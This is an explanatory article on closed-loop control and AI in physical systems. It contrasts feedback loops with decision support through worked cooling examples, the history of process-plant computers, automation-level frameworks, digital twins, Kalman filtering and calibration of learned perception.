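# Closed-loop AI in physical systems: sensing, modelling, decision, action and feedback, and how they differ from decision support

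## What a closed loop is and what a decision-support tool is

In a closed loop, a system measures the result of each action and uses it to help determine the next one, without a person relaying the information. A household thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature, switches the furnace on or off, and measures again. Closed-loop AI uses learned software in such a loop. The system repeatedly measures a physical process, updates its model of the process, chooses an action, carries it out and measures the result.

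A decision-support tool is software that informs or recommends, while a person decides and acts. It may use the same sensors and model as a closed loop. Google's cooling software for data centres, for example, first recommended settings to operators and later applied them directly. The two kinds of system differ in what carries signals from the machinery to the computer and back, and a system can change from one kind to the other without any change to its model.

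### The parts of a loop

Control engineers call the physical process they want to regulate the *plant*. It can be a cooling system, a vehicle or a patient's blood glucose. The plant's *state* is the set of quantities that, together with future inputs, determine what the plant does next. For a car on a straight road, position and speed are roughly enough. A *sensor* measures part of the state, always with some error, so the rest of the system works from a *state estimate*, which is a best guess with its uncertainty. A *model* predicts the next state from the present state and an action. It can be derived from physics or learned from data. The *controller*, which machine-learning researchers call a *policy*, turns the state estimate into an action. An *actuator*, such as a valve or a motor, applies the action to the plant. A *disturbance* is any influence on the plant other than the controller's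 actions, such as a hill or a hot afternoon. *Feedback* means sending the measured result back to the controller.

Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a textbook chapter, illustrates the cycle with a house on a cold day. It is 50°F outside and the thermostat is set to 55°F. At 6 a.m. the *setpoint*, the target value the controller must hold, steps up to 65°F. The reading is now below the setpoint, so the control logic opens the gas valve and lights the furnace. Heat enters the house faster than it escapes, the room warms until it is slightly above 65°F, and the furnace shuts off. The room then cools slowly, because the house is well insulated, until it is slightly below the setpoint and the furnace lights again. The house is the plant, the furnace is the actuator, and the flow of heat to the cold outside is the disturbance. The chapter counts the actuator as part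 of the plant, but separating them makes it easier to say which has failed. This loop has no predictive model, so closing a loop evidently takes very little intelligence.

A closed loop needs its sensor in the right place. The textbook describes how one co-author's kitchen renovation put new ovens against the wall behind his thermostat. When dinner bakes on a cold day, the ovens warm the thermostat, the heating stays off, and his study gets very cold. The thermostat is working correctly, but the temperature it holds steady is no longer that of the house.

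### The cooling example: a schedule against feedback

An invented plant with a single variable makes the difference between open and closed loops easy to calculate. Take a room full of equipment, and let x be its temperature in degrees above target. Time moves in steps of five minutes, and the temperature follows

x[t+1] = 0.9·x[t] − 0.5·u[t] + d[t]

where u is extra cooling and d is the heat load, which is the disturbance. The 0.9 means that a tenth of any excess leaks away by itself in each step. A unit of extra cooling takes half a degree off the next reading, and the heat load puts d degrees on.

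The temperature settles when x[t+1] equals x[t], which gives x = 10·(d − 0.5·u). With d = 0.3 and no action, x settles at 3.0.

An engineer who has measured the load can do better with a schedule. A fixed u = 0.6 removes 0.3 degrees per step, exactly what the load adds, and x settles at 0. This is *open loop* control, which sets actions without using measurements of their results. If d rises to 0.5, the schedule still removes 0.3 degrees per step, and x drifts up to 2.0.

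The alternative is to set u to the latest reading, so u = x. The *gain* is the strength of the controller's response to a given deviation from target, and here it is 1. The equation then becomes x[t+1] = 0.4·x[t] + d[t], and x settles at d/0.6, which is 0.5 degrees when d = 0.3 and 0.83 degrees when d = 0.5.

In one turn of this loop, just after the load has risen, the sensor reads 0.5, the controller sets u = 0.5, and the valve opens by that much. Over the next five minutes the room loses 0.05 degrees through leakage and 0.25 through the extra cooling, and gains 0.5 from the load, so the next reading is 0.7. The controller then sets u = 0.7, and the readings after that are 0.78 and 0.81. The rule u = x doesn't use a model, but a model would reveal how much the load had risen. With the load still set at 0.3, it would predict a reading of 0.5 where the sensor shows 0.7, and the difference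 of 0.2 is exactly the unreported rise in load.

| Rule | Settles at, d = 0.3 | Settles at, d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No extra cooling | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Schedule, u = 0.6 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Feedback, u = x | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Schedule plus feedback, u = 0.6 + x | 0 | 0.33 |

The schedule hits the target exactly at one load and gets worse quickly on either side of that load. When the load rises, the result moves by 2.0 degrees under the schedule and by 0.33 under feedback, a sixth as much. But feedback alone never reaches the target, because under u = x there is extra cooling only while there is excess heat. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the companion page to a control textbook, explains that in general a response in proportion to the error does not by itself bring the error to zero, so engineers add an integral term, which builds up for as long as an error persists, to remove the rest.

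Planning sometimes works better than feedback. With these numbers, the schedule comes closer to the target than u = x for any load between about 0.26 and 0.36. Anyone with a reliable forecast of the load has good reason to use it, and the last row of the table gives the result of combining planning with feedback. Pearson calls the planned part feedforward and gives the example of a power station, where operators know the daily cycle of electricity demand and can prepare the boiler before steam flow rises.

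A schedule also relies on the equipment behaving as it did when someone measured it. Suppose the valve clogs, and a unit of extra cooling now lowers the temperature by only 0.4 degrees. With d = 0.3, both arrangements then settle at 0.6, up from 0 for the schedule and 0.5 for feedback.

Pearson makes the same comparison for a car's cruise control. Each degree of throttle adds 10 mph, and a 1 per cent uphill grade slows the car by 5 mph. With the throttle fixed for 65 mph, the car slows to 60 mph on the hill, an error of 7.69 per cent. With feedback and a controller gain of 10, the chapter gives the error as 0.0769 per cent. This understates the error from the 65 mph the driver asked for, because it compares the speed on the hill with the closed-loop speed on the flat, which is 64.4 mph. Measured against 65 mph, the shortfall on the hill is about 0.7 mph, or 1.1 per cent. Feedback reduces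 the effect of the hill by a factor of 101 but introduces a small error on level ground that the open-loop car did not have.

A higher gain shrinks that error up to a point, beyond which the corrections themselves drive the plant, as when someone turns up a public-address amplifier until it squeals. According to FBSwiki, feedback also lets sensor noise into the plant and makes the whole system more complex, since the behaviour of each part depends on the others. A fixed schedule has none of these problems, and a broken thermometer doesn't affect it.

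### When a person closes the loop

If an operator replaces the controller, reading the measurement on a screen and turning the valve by hand, information still travels all the way round. Pearson calls this manual control. FBSwiki defines a closed loop as systems connected in a cycle, so the operator and the room would qualify. But nearly every advisory tool is part of some cycle that a person eventually completes, so this broad definition does little to separate advice from control. The narrower definition separates them by requiring that no person carry the signal.

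If the operator reads the screen every five minutes and always sets u = x, the temperature follows exactly the same path as under the automatic rule. Few operators work like that. Suppose instead that u is fixed at 0.6 and the operator checks the screen once an hour. If the load rises to 0.5 just after one check, the plant runs open loop until the next, despite the screen, and by then the room is 1.4 degrees above target.

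The operator has knowledge that the rule u = x lacks. A person can notice that a door is open, or doubt a reading that jumps ten degrees in a minute. A design that removes the person must supply that knowledge another way or work without it.

A person in the loop can also fail, however. Pearson retells a story about a new employee at a nitroglycerin factory whose job was to keep a temperature reading below 300 degrees. A supervisor on a routine tour realised that the batch was dangerously hot and found the worker holding the thermometer under a cold tap. They got out just before the explosion. The chapter concludes that automatic control is sometimes better than manual, but the story doesn't clearly support this. A controller with the same instruction might also have cooled the thermometer if it could, and it was a supervisor with a wider view of the job who noticed the problem.

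### Four stages of automation

Many designs fall between a screen that only displays information and a full closed loop. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) classifies them by dividing the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each stage of a system to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have used and debated this model ever since.

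In the cooling example, acquiring information means reading the thermometer. Analysis means working out that the load has risen and that the room is heading for 2.0 degrees. Selection is the choice of a value for u, and carrying it out is the movement of the valve. Five common arrangements divide the work like this:

| Arrangement | Acquire | Analyse | Select | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard | Software | Person | Person | Person |
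| Forecast | Software | Software | Person | Person |
| Recommender | Software | Software | Software proposes, person chooses | Person |
| Approve-or-reject | Software | Software | Software chooses, person may refuse | Software, once the person approves |
| Full loop | Software | Software | Software | Software |

Real products often fit more than one row, since most dashboards do some analysis and many recommenders have a button that applies the recommendation. Approve-or-reject systems are hard to classify because software does the work at all four stages, but nothing moves until a person approves. If the operator walks away, the valve stays where it was and the room is back on a fixed setting.

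The stages classify work, but a closed loop also needs a path from the last stage back to the first. A lawn sprinkler on a timer starts and stops without human help, yet it is open loop because no sensor checks the soil. A product can therefore be fully automatic at the fourth stage without being closed loop.

Slides from NASA reduce the four stages to two questions, "what's going on" and "what do we do?" MITRE's *Automation in Aviation* draws on a five-level scale by Endsley and Kiris (1995). At the decision-support level, the system suggests, and the human decides and acts. The three higher levels are systems that act with the person's consent, systems that act unless the person vetoes, and full automation.

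### Ten levels and the dispute over them

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale in 1978, before the four stages were proposed, in a report on undersea teleoperators, machines that people control from a distance. At level 1 the human gets no help. The computer offers a complete set of options at level 2, a few at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto the action. From level 7 upward it acts without asking. It always informs the human afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the human altogether.

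Levels 2 to 4 are decision support in the sense used above, and level 5 is the approve-or-reject system. Level 6 is a borderline case, because the action goes ahead unless the human objects. From level 7 up, the loop runs without waiting for anyone. Levels 7 to 10 differ only in what the human is told about the action, which matters a good deal to the human but doesn't affect the temperature of the room.

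Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to placing human control and automation at opposite ends of a single line, because designers will then believe that more of one must mean less of the other. He proposes two separate axes. A piano has high human control and low automation, and an airbag has the reverse. He wants designers to aim for high levels of both, at least for complex and poorly understood tasks, and gives the example of surgical robots that let surgeons make more precise incisions in hard-to-reach places. He also marks out dangerous regions, including one for excessive automation, where he places the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX. The pilots' manual did not describe this software, which depended on one angle-of-attack sensor.

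Johnson and colleagues (2018) take a different approach, "co-active design". *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019) summarises the method as starting with how the person and the machine depend on each other, and using that to decide what designers should automate. Their views only partly fit with those of Shneiderman, who rejects the suggestion, which he finds in earlier work by Johnson's group, that computers are teammates.

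The thermostat supports this objection only in part. Every action is automatic and the householder still controls the temperature, but only by setting the target in advance. For any single decision, there is still a trade-off between automation and human control, because the valve either waits for a person or it doesn't, and choosing the setpoint doesn't stop a wrong action in the next five minutes. The surgical robot is a better example, since the surgeon directs the incision as it happens. However, the four stages can already describe it, with little automation in selecting the action and a lot in carrying it out. Shneiderman accepts that the stages refine the scale but objects that full automation remains the implied goal.

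Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, responds to David Kaber's critique of the framework. Wickens argues that a partly simplified and partly elaborated trade-off model could address some of Kaber's concerns about the framework's usefulness in design. The model combines stages and levels into a "degree of automation", which rises when software takes over a later stage or does more within a stage. A higher degree should improve performance and reduce workload while the automation works, but leave people less able to cope when it fails, because they have lost track of what the system is doing. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. Here, the scale is used to compare the benefits and drawbacks of different degrees of automation, and the highest degree is not necessarily the best.

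In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues report that their meta-analysis of 18 studies found evidence for both sides of the trade-off, the benefits in routine operation and the losses when automation fails. The losses were most likely where automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions, which in the table above is the step from the forecast to the recommender. If that is right, a tool can begin to weaken its users' ability to manage the plant while it is still only giving advice.

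In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning argue for discarding the levels. They point out that only four of the 18 studies included anyone other than students. Of those four, one found that more automation improved routine performance, one found that it made performance worse, and two found no effect. They add that several airlines gave up rigid definitions of levels after trying them in operation, because pilots switch autopilot features on and off independently, in combinations that have no natural order. Nobody at a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling said yes when a speaker asked whether anyone found the concept useful.

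The same two researchers later reported a study in a nuclear power plant simulator that did not find the lumberjack effect among professional operators. Wickens and colleagues replied that it was not a proper test, because the scenario involved a failed valve in the plant, whereas the model concerns failures of the support software. They added that the study measured whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew what the readings were, and that the operators' own ratings did fit the model. This seems a fair defence of the hypothesis, but it doesn't confirm it, and Wickens and colleagues themselves call the evidence from complex simulations ambiguous.

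The stages and levels are therefore more reliable for description than for prediction. Whether a product moves the valve itself or leaves that to an operator is a matter of fact, but it is much less certain how much worse professionals in real control rooms will cope with a failure after the software takes over one more stage. Sheridan, who helped to create both schemes, doubts that dividing work between people and machines can ever become a science. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes him as expecting the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

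## Earlier designs, from operating guides to digital twins

By the late 1950s, two decades before Sheridan and Verplank published their scale, engineers were choosing between computers that advise and computers that act. The designs they tried differ from each other, and from later ones, in which links between measurement, model, decision and actuator are automatic and which depend on a person.

### Operating guides

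Refineries and chemical plants of the 1950s already contained many closed loops. Each conventional controller, often powered by compressed air, held one temperature, pressure or flow at its setpoint. Operators chose the setpoints, and engineers hoped to have a computer do this instead.

Operating a plant was hard because the operator could not directly set the qualities of the product. In his 1957 address *Use of Digital Control Systems in the Process Industries*, Phister sorted a plant's variables into three groups. Product variables, such as composition or colour, define the quality of the output. Intermediate variables, such as the flow through a pipe, are the ones an operator can adjust. Independent variables, such as the weather or the make-up of iron ore, are disturbances. To get the right colour, for example, the operator had to find the flows and temperatures that would produce it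 under that day's disturbances.

The first digital equipment gave operators little help. From 1954, companies installed data loggers, which turned instrument readings into digital records. Freilich (1959), in *Process Computer Control*, judged that loggers rarely paid for themselves in an operating plant, because they had no more influence on the process than chart recorders. An *operating guide*, a set of figures calculated for the operator, was more useful. The figures might be yields and heat balances that helped him choose new setpoints, or the recommended setpoints themselves.

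Early in 1956, engineers from DuPont and Burroughs, the computer company where Freilich worked, sent about ten measurements from a chemical process at Niagara Falls by telephone line to a computer in Philadelphia. The computer calculated the yield, production rate and material losses. As far as Freilich knew, no digital computer had worked in real time with a chemical process before. That August, a power company near Pittsburgh sent readings from a new boiler to New York by teletype and received results within an hour, which allowed 322 test runs in less than a month. Both installations were temporary. In an on-line guide of this kind, the measurements reach the computer by wire and a person uses the results to adjust the controls. Freilich described the loop as closed "in real-time, through the operator".

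With an off-line guide, people collected readings from charts and logbooks, punched them onto cards for the computer and later took the printed guide back to the control room. Phister (1959), in *How To Plan Computer Control*, objected to the delays and errors, but his main argument was that conditions changed too often for a guide to keep up. Only a few disturbances matter in most processes, but these often change several times a day, and sometimes every hour or minute. The best setpoints change with them, so a guide soon goes out of date, and one that covered every combination would be too long to use.

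In the cooling example, the setting u = 2d exactly removes a heat load d, so a guide could list 0.6 for a load of 0.3 and 1.0 for a load of 0.5. But a guide covering four disturbances at ten levels each would need 10,000 lines. The room would also drift between one guide and the next, as it did under the fixed schedule.

### Closing the loop at Port Arthur

A computer that reads the instruments and changes the setpoints itself avoids both problems. In 1959 Texaco and the Ramo-Wooldridge company used an RW-300 computer for closed-loop control of a polymerization process at Texaco's refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. The Computer History Museum's catalogue entry for a photograph, *Texaco refinery, Port Arthur, Texas*, credits the system with higher operating efficiency and lower catalyst costs, but gives no figures.

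In this kind of design, the conventional controllers stayed in place and continued to handle fast fluctuations, while the computer adjusted their setpoints every few minutes or every hour. If the computer failed, the controllers could keep the plant running, with an operator choosing the setpoints again.

Phister put the cost of a system at $200,000 to $300,000. His rule of thumb was that it should pay for itself in two years. The value the process added to its raw materials each year, multiplied by the largest percentage improvement expected, therefore had to be at least half the system's cost. For a $250,000 system and a 2 per cent improvement, the process would have to add at least $6.25 million of value a year.

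The model consisted of three sets of equations. One gave profit as the value of the products minus the cost of raw materials and any operating costs that varied with the settings. Another gave the limits, such as keeping a reactor below 500 psi. The third related the product's properties to everything that affected them. Engineers found these hardest to derive, because chemical theory gave only a rough idea and plant records were incomplete. Phister argued that approximate equations, applied all the time, would still do better than an operator with a "limited, qualitative understanding" of the process. This is plausible for frequent small corrections, but less so for events that the equations leave out. The article gives no results from a working plant, and Phister's employer sold the RW-300.

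A person could still supply some of the data in such a loop. Where no instrument could measure a product property continuously, Phister suggested laboratory analyses, as seldom as once a day if necessary. Someone would enter the results on punched cards or tape, and the computer would extrapolate between them.

The main reason for closing the loop was to improve production rather than save labour. In his 1957 address, Phister expected the computer to make decisions "so complex that they are not made now at all", with financial gains coming from higher yields, fewer shutdowns, steadier quality and less wasted material. He accepted that computers might reduce staff, but thought this would matter less than in office work because process plants already used their workers effectively.

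Freilich gave three reasons for keeping the operator. When a computer that prints guides breaks down, the plant is no worse off than it was without one. The operator can handle unusual situations without anyone having to write a program for them. Automatic setpoint changes are hard to keep stable in processes that respond slowly. But he didn't see guides as the final form of the technology. Some installations could already switch to automatic setpoint changes once their owners had enough data and confidence.

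Phister made this switch part of the start-up procedure. Engineers would first connect the instruments and check the wiring. The computer would then print guides for days or weeks, while operators examined them and made the adjustments. Finally, the engineers would connect the computer's outputs to the controllers, one at a time. An operating guide used in this way was an unfinished closed loop, with the same measurements, model and objective, that lacked only the connection to the controllers.

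### Direct digital control

The next design removed the conventional controllers as well. In *direct digital control*, a single computer reads each measurement in turn, compares it with the setpoint and moves the valve. Kloch and Schoeffler (1964), in *Direct digital control at the threshold*, give the calculation for each loop, which is short enough to repeat for hundreds of loops:

Δm[n] = A·e[n] + B·e[n−1]

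Here m is the signal to the valve, e is the error, and A and B are constants. In the cooling example, e is x, m is u, A = 1.2 and B = −1. If the room stays x degrees above target, the formula adds 0.2·x to the cooling at every step, so the temperature can settle only when x is zero. This removes the error that the rule u = x left.

The reasons for this change were cost and precision. Monsanto and Bunker-Ramo tried the method on a distillation column with ten loops at an ethylene plant in Texas City, using an RW-300 in place of a purpose-built machine. All ten loops responded at least as well as under analogue controllers, and most responded faster and more smoothly. The trial led to an estimate that a plant with 200 loops would save $500 to $1,000 per loop, or $100,000 to $200,000 in total.

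The disadvantage was that a computer failure could stop every control loop, whereas a failed analogue controller stopped only one. According to Kloch and Schoeffler, users wanted the computer to be available 99.95 per cent of the time, which allows about four hours of failure a year, and existing machines would have to become roughly ten times more reliable to achieve this.

International Paper's experience shows how much this mattered. In Richardson's *We've Heard of ROLMs; But What the Heck is a Dual-ROLM?*, one of the company's engineers recalls walking into a control room and seeing the controllers' knobs turn by themselves as an IBM 1800 changed the setpoints. But staff often ran the processes by hand, and the 1800 ended up doing little more than collecting data. The company then tried direct digital control with minicomputers, but the computers failed so often that engineers had to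 drive up to four hours each way to bring spare parts to the mills. While a computer was down, the mill needed an extra operator.

In 1981 the company opened a mill in Mansfield, Louisiana, with no manual controls. A second computer with the same software served as a backup, and if neither computer ran, the mill stopped. In 1959 Phister had instead assumed that operators would take over every couple of months and that managers would have to keep them trained for it.

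### Decision-support systems

The management researchers Gorry and Morton (1971), in *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, divided decisions by how fully someone could write down a procedure for making them. They used the economist Herbert Simon's three phases of a decision: finding the problem, working out possible solutions and choosing one. A decision is fully structured if there is a rule for each phase. Reordering stock is an example, at least when demand is predictable, because a low stock level signals the problem and a formula gives the size of the order, so no one needs to think about it. Company mergers and new products are mostly unstructured, because people disagree about what the problem is or what would count as a good answer.

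Gorry and Morton wanted computers to help with unstructured and partly structured decisions. They called the tools "management decision systems", a name that was replaced by "decision support systems" during the 1970s. They thought most managers already had enough information but needed better ways to understand it, because their mental models were primitive. A system could let a manager try out assumptions and see the consequences, and would be useful partly because the manager learned from it.

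Michael Scott Morton had already run an experiment of this kind. *A Brief History of Decision Support Systems* (Power) recounts that in 1966–67 marketing and production managers used a display screen and a light pen to coordinate production plans for laundry equipment. Keen and Scott Morton's textbook (1978) uses the laundry case in its opening chapter, after discussing structured tasks and the difference between effective and efficient decisions. INPUT (1981), a report on the field, lists a similar definition, in which such systems help managers with semi-structured tasks, support their judgement without replacing it, and make decisions more effective, not just quicker or cheaper.

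Connecting a decision-support system to an actuator would usually not turn it into a control system, because it produces no decision for the actuator to carry out. Scott Morton (1978), in *Some Perspectives on Computerized Management Decision Making Systems*, contrasts support with refinery process control, which he calls a classic illustration of computers *making* decisions. At a refinery, engineers could write the objective as an equation and check each result with instruments. If an operator still turned the knobs, this was because no one had installed the connection or no one yet trusted it. A merger has no agreed equation for success, and its result arrives only once, perhaps years later.

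The boundary does move, however. Scott Morton used games to explain it. Computers of the time could play perfect noughts and crosses, but no chess program could seriously challenge a good player. He therefore imagined a chess assistant that would suggest opening moves from a database, mostly answer "what if" questions in the middle game, and take over the endgame. Chess programs are now far better than any human player, so they no longer need human judgement in the middle game.

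Gorry and Morton expected that a decision could start with support and end with automation. Reordering stock had once been the job of a well-paid manager, but by 1971 a formula did it better than most people for standard items. They thought that building a support system would speed up this change, because it makes managers explain how they decide. But they also believed that unstructured problems would never run out, with ten more for every one solved, so decision support would still have its own purpose.

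Ginzberg and Stohr (1982), in *Decision Support Systems*, add another reason by defining these systems as ones for situations where automating the whole decision is either not possible or not desirable. "Not desirable" covers decisions that a computer could make but that people want to keep. They also report Moore and Chang's (1980) objection that a problem is structured or unstructured only for a particular decision-maker. This makes it harder to sort decisions into two groups, but it doesn't remove the difference between helping someone judge and acting for them. Power, Heavin and Keenan (2019), in *Decision Systems Redux*, still treat decision automation and decision support as separate kinds of system.

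### Cyber-physical systems and autonomic computing

In a 2008 paper on design challenges, the computer scientist Edward Lee described *cyber-physical systems* as integrations of computation with physical processes. Computers and networks monitor and control the processes, usually through feedback loops. The Port Arthur refinery would count as one. Lee was mainly concerned with timing, because ordinary programming languages specify what a program calculates but not how long it takes, and a command to a physical process can be wrong if it arrives late.

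The term "cyber-physical system" therefore describes how software is joined to machinery and implies little about how sophisticated the decisions are. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, points out that such a system can work well with fixed control logic and no broad ability to adapt.

In 2003, Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess of IBM proposed a similar loop for computers, under the name *autonomic computing*. Software called an autonomic manager monitors something like a server or a database, analyses the readings, plans a change and executes it, using a shared store of knowledge at each step. They proposed this because computer systems were becoming too complicated for administrators to tune by hand, a reason close to Phister's. Administrators would still set the goals.

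The four steps resemble the four stages of automation, but Kephart and Chess meant their loop to run without an administrator in it. Recovering from a bad change is also easier in their computing systems than in a refinery, because a manager can often restart a server. *Physical AI* notes that physical systems generally have no easy and exact way to reset.

### Digital models, shadows and twins

A *digital twin* is roughly a computer model of one physical thing, such as a specific turbine or production line, that stays up to date with it. People use the term loosely, so a 2018 review of the manufacturing literature by Kritzinger and colleagues proposed a classification based on how data flows. In a *digital model*, people transfer data manually in both directions between the physical object and the model. In a *digital shadow*, data flows automatically only from the object to the model. In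 a digital twin, it flows automatically in both directions.

In the cooling example, a spreadsheet is a digital model if someone types in the temperature. It becomes a digital shadow if the thermometer sends readings to it directly, and a digital twin if the spreadsheet's output also sets the valve. Data flowed as in a shadow at Niagara Falls in 1956 and as in a twin at Port Arthur, although the calculations were much simpler than in most systems now called shadows or twins.

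*Physical AI* requires a digital twin to be tied to an identifiable physical counterpart and updated from it, but doesn't require the twin to select or carry out any action. A turbine model that receives live data and only warns engineers of wear would be a digital twin under this definition, but a digital shadow under that of Kritzinger and colleagues.

Even the stricter definition doesn't guarantee a closed loop. It requires changes in the digital object to reach the physical one automatically, but an operator could make those changes, for instance by dragging a setpoint on a screen. A buyer of a "digital twin" still has to ask whether it acts on the physical system, and whether anyone approves the action first.

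### What is new in physical AI

*Physical AI* defines its subject as an artificial system's ability to perceive physical conditions, represent the effects of its actions, and choose and carry out actions through physical equipment, using feedback to reach its objectives. The system needn't be a robot. One of the monograph's examples is a controller that learned to shape the plasma in a fusion device by adjusting magnets. A model or planner alone doesn't count, because it doesn't close the loop.

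According to the monograph, the loop is old, since conventional automation already uses feedback. The claimed advance is the ability to keep the loop working when conditions differ from those the designers anticipated. Classical control holds a process near a setpoint against modelled disturbances, whereas physical AI is supposed to re-estimate the state, replan and recover when the task or the surroundings change.

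The earlier designs relied on an operator to handle what the program could not. The direct digital controller that Kloch and Schoeffler described would check whether each reading was within its limits and, if not, sound an alarm and return control to the operator. Freilich also kept the operator for anything outside the program's scope. The new claim is that software can do part of this work.

A similar ambition dates back to at least 1959, when Freilich reported that researchers at the Case Institute of Technology wanted a computer to change its own equations until they agreed with the real process. Engineers already called this adaptive control, but the equations described one process with a known goal. The monograph covers a wider range, from a factory arm that picks up a part again after it shifts to a system that works out what someone wants from an instruction or a demonstration.

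It also says that the difference from conventional automation is one of degree, and that its definition is a way of organising the subject, not a consensus. A buyer or regulator therefore can't tell from the label how far conditions can change before a particular product stops working, and can find out only from tests under changed conditions.

The table shows who or what performs each step in the loop. The rows for process plants describe the choice of setpoints, except the row for direct digital control, which describes the lower-level control loops.

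| Design | Measurement to model | Model to decision | Decision to actuator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data logger | Automatic recording, but no control model | Person | Person |
| Off-line operating guide | Person | Computer recommends, person chooses | Person |
| On-line operating guide | Automatic | Computer informs or recommends, person chooses | Person |
| Automatic setpoint control, as at Port Arthur | Automatic, sometimes with laboratory results entered by hand | Automatic | Automatic, through conventional controllers |
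| Direct digital control | Automatic | Automatic, with setpoints from an operator or another computer | Automatic |
| Decision-support system | Person or database | Person | Person |
| Cyber-physical system | Usually automatic | Usually automatic, often by fixed rules | Usually automatic |
| Autonomic computing | Automatic | Automatic, within goals that people set | Automatic |
| Digital model | Person | Person or software | Person |
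| Digital shadow | Automatic | Person or software | Person |
| Digital twin (Kritzinger and colleagues) | Automatic | Person or software | Automatic |
| Physical AI | Automatic | Automatic, including a new plan when conditions change | Automatic |

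## Sensing and estimating the state

In most of the designs in that table, measurements reach the model automatically, but they give an inexact and incomplete picture of the state. Every sensor makes small errors, and readings arrive late and are sometimes simply wrong. The thermometer in the cooling example also measures the temperature at only one spot and doesn't measure the heat load at all.

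Calculating an unmeasured quantity directly from raw readings can produce large errors. Suppose a car measures its position ten times a second, with a typical error of half a metre. Dividing the distance between two successive readings by the time between them gives a speed with a typical error of about 7 metres per second, or 25 km/h. A human operator can watch a needle for a while and ignore the jitter, but an automatic system needs an explicit method for filtering it out.

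### Sampling, time alignment and fusion

A digital system reads its sensors at intervals and has no information about what happens in between. If a compressor in the cooling example switches on and off in a cycle of exactly five minutes, and the readings are also five minutes apart, every reading falls at the same point in the cycle and the temperature looks steady. If the cycle lasts five and a half minutes, the readings show a slow wave that repeats every 55 minutes, although nothing in the room changes that slowly. Engineers call this *aliasing*. To avoid it, they sample more than twice per cycle of the fastest variation, or remove the fast variation before sampling.

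Readings from different sensors also refer to different moments. A car moving at 20 metres per second towards a parked van might have a radar reading that is 20 milliseconds old and a camera result that is 100 milliseconds old. The two distances would then differ by 1.6 metres, even if both were exact when measured. The usual remedy is to timestamp each measurement and use a model of the car's motion to adjust them all to the same moment. *Intelligent Sensing-to-Action for Robust Autonomy at the Edge* (Trivedi, Tayebati and colleagues, 2025) lists these synchronisation delays among the difficulties for robots and vehicles that do their own computing.

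After aligning the readings, the system can combine them, which engineers call *sensor fusion*. If the sensors' errors are independent, the best weight for each reading is inversely proportional to its sensor's *variance*, the average squared size of the random error. More precise sensors therefore get more weight. Two thermometers with independent errors and a variance of 1.0 each give an average with a variance of 0.5. But errors are often not independent. Two thermometers above the same hot machine, for example, share an error that averaging can't remove.

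### The one-variable Kalman filter

The *Kalman filter*, which the engineer Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960, treats the model's prediction as another sensor reading. It repeats three steps: predict, compare and correct.

In the cooling example, let x̂ be the latest estimate of the temperature and V its variance. The filter first predicts the next temperature, m, and the variance of that prediction, P:

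m = 0.9·x̂ − 0.5·u + 0.3

P = 0.81·V + Q

The 0.3 is the expected heat load. The 0.81 is 0.9 squared, because an error in the old estimate shrinks at the same rate as the excess heat. Q is the variance that unpredictable changes in the load add in each step.

The filter then compares the prediction with the new reading, z. Engineers call the difference, z − m, the *innovation*. Finally, the filter corrects the prediction by a fraction K of the innovation, where R is the variance of the measurement:

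K = P/(P + R)

new x̂ = m + K·(z − m)

new V = (1 − K)·P

Suppose the prediction is 2.0 with a variance of 0.5, and the sensor reads 3.0 with a variance of 1.0. Then the Kalman gain K is 0.5/1.5, or 1/3. The new estimate is 2.33 and its variance is 0.33. The estimate is closer to the prediction than to the reading because the prediction is more precise. Combining them gives a lower variance than either has alone.

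Over the next five minutes the uncertainty grows again. If Q is 0.23, P returns to 0.81·0.33 + 0.23 = 0.5, so K is 1/3 at the next step too. A much better sensor would bring K close to 1, so the estimate would follow the readings, while a much better model would bring K close to 0, so the readings would hardly change it.

No other linear method gives a smaller average squared error if the plant is linear, the errors average zero and the variances are right. Engineers have extended the filter to vehicles and aircraft, whose equations are not linear. The stated variance, V, depends only on P and R, not on the reading. If the sensor had read 30 instead of 3, the estimate would have jumped to 11.33, still with a stated variance of 0.33.

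### Learned perception

Learned perception uses a neural network, trained on labelled examples, to turn camera images or laser scans into measurements that a filter can use, such as the position and size of each object. A camera produces millions of pixel values, which do not directly give quantities such as the distance to a pedestrian. Learned perception can also measure things for which no conventional instrument exists.

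The filter also needs R, the variance of the measurement error. An engineer can measure this for a thermometer in a laboratory, but a neural network's error changes with the scene. Most networks give a confidence score with each detection, but the score isn't a variance and may not be *calibrated*. If an estimate is calibrated, its stated 90 per cent range, for example, contains the true position nine times out of ten.

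A wrong R can make the estimate less accurate than the prediction alone. Suppose the network supplies R = 0.1 in the example above when the true variance is 1.0. K rises to 0.83 and the estimate to 2.83. The filter computes a variance of 0.08 for this estimate, but the true variance is 0.71, which is higher than the prediction's 0.5.

*Query2Uncertainty* (2026) covers networks that locate objects in three dimensions for vehicles. Their uncertainty estimates become miscalibrated in conditions unlike those they were trained on, such as heavy rain or snow. Developers can correct the estimates after training, but a correction fitted to familiar conditions fails in unfamiliar ones, when the filter's R most has to be accurate. The paper presents a calibration method that did better than the alternatives in both kinds of conditions, for one camera-based and one laser-based model. It also notes that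 the field had no common benchmark for the quality of these estimates, which makes it hard for a buyer to compare products.

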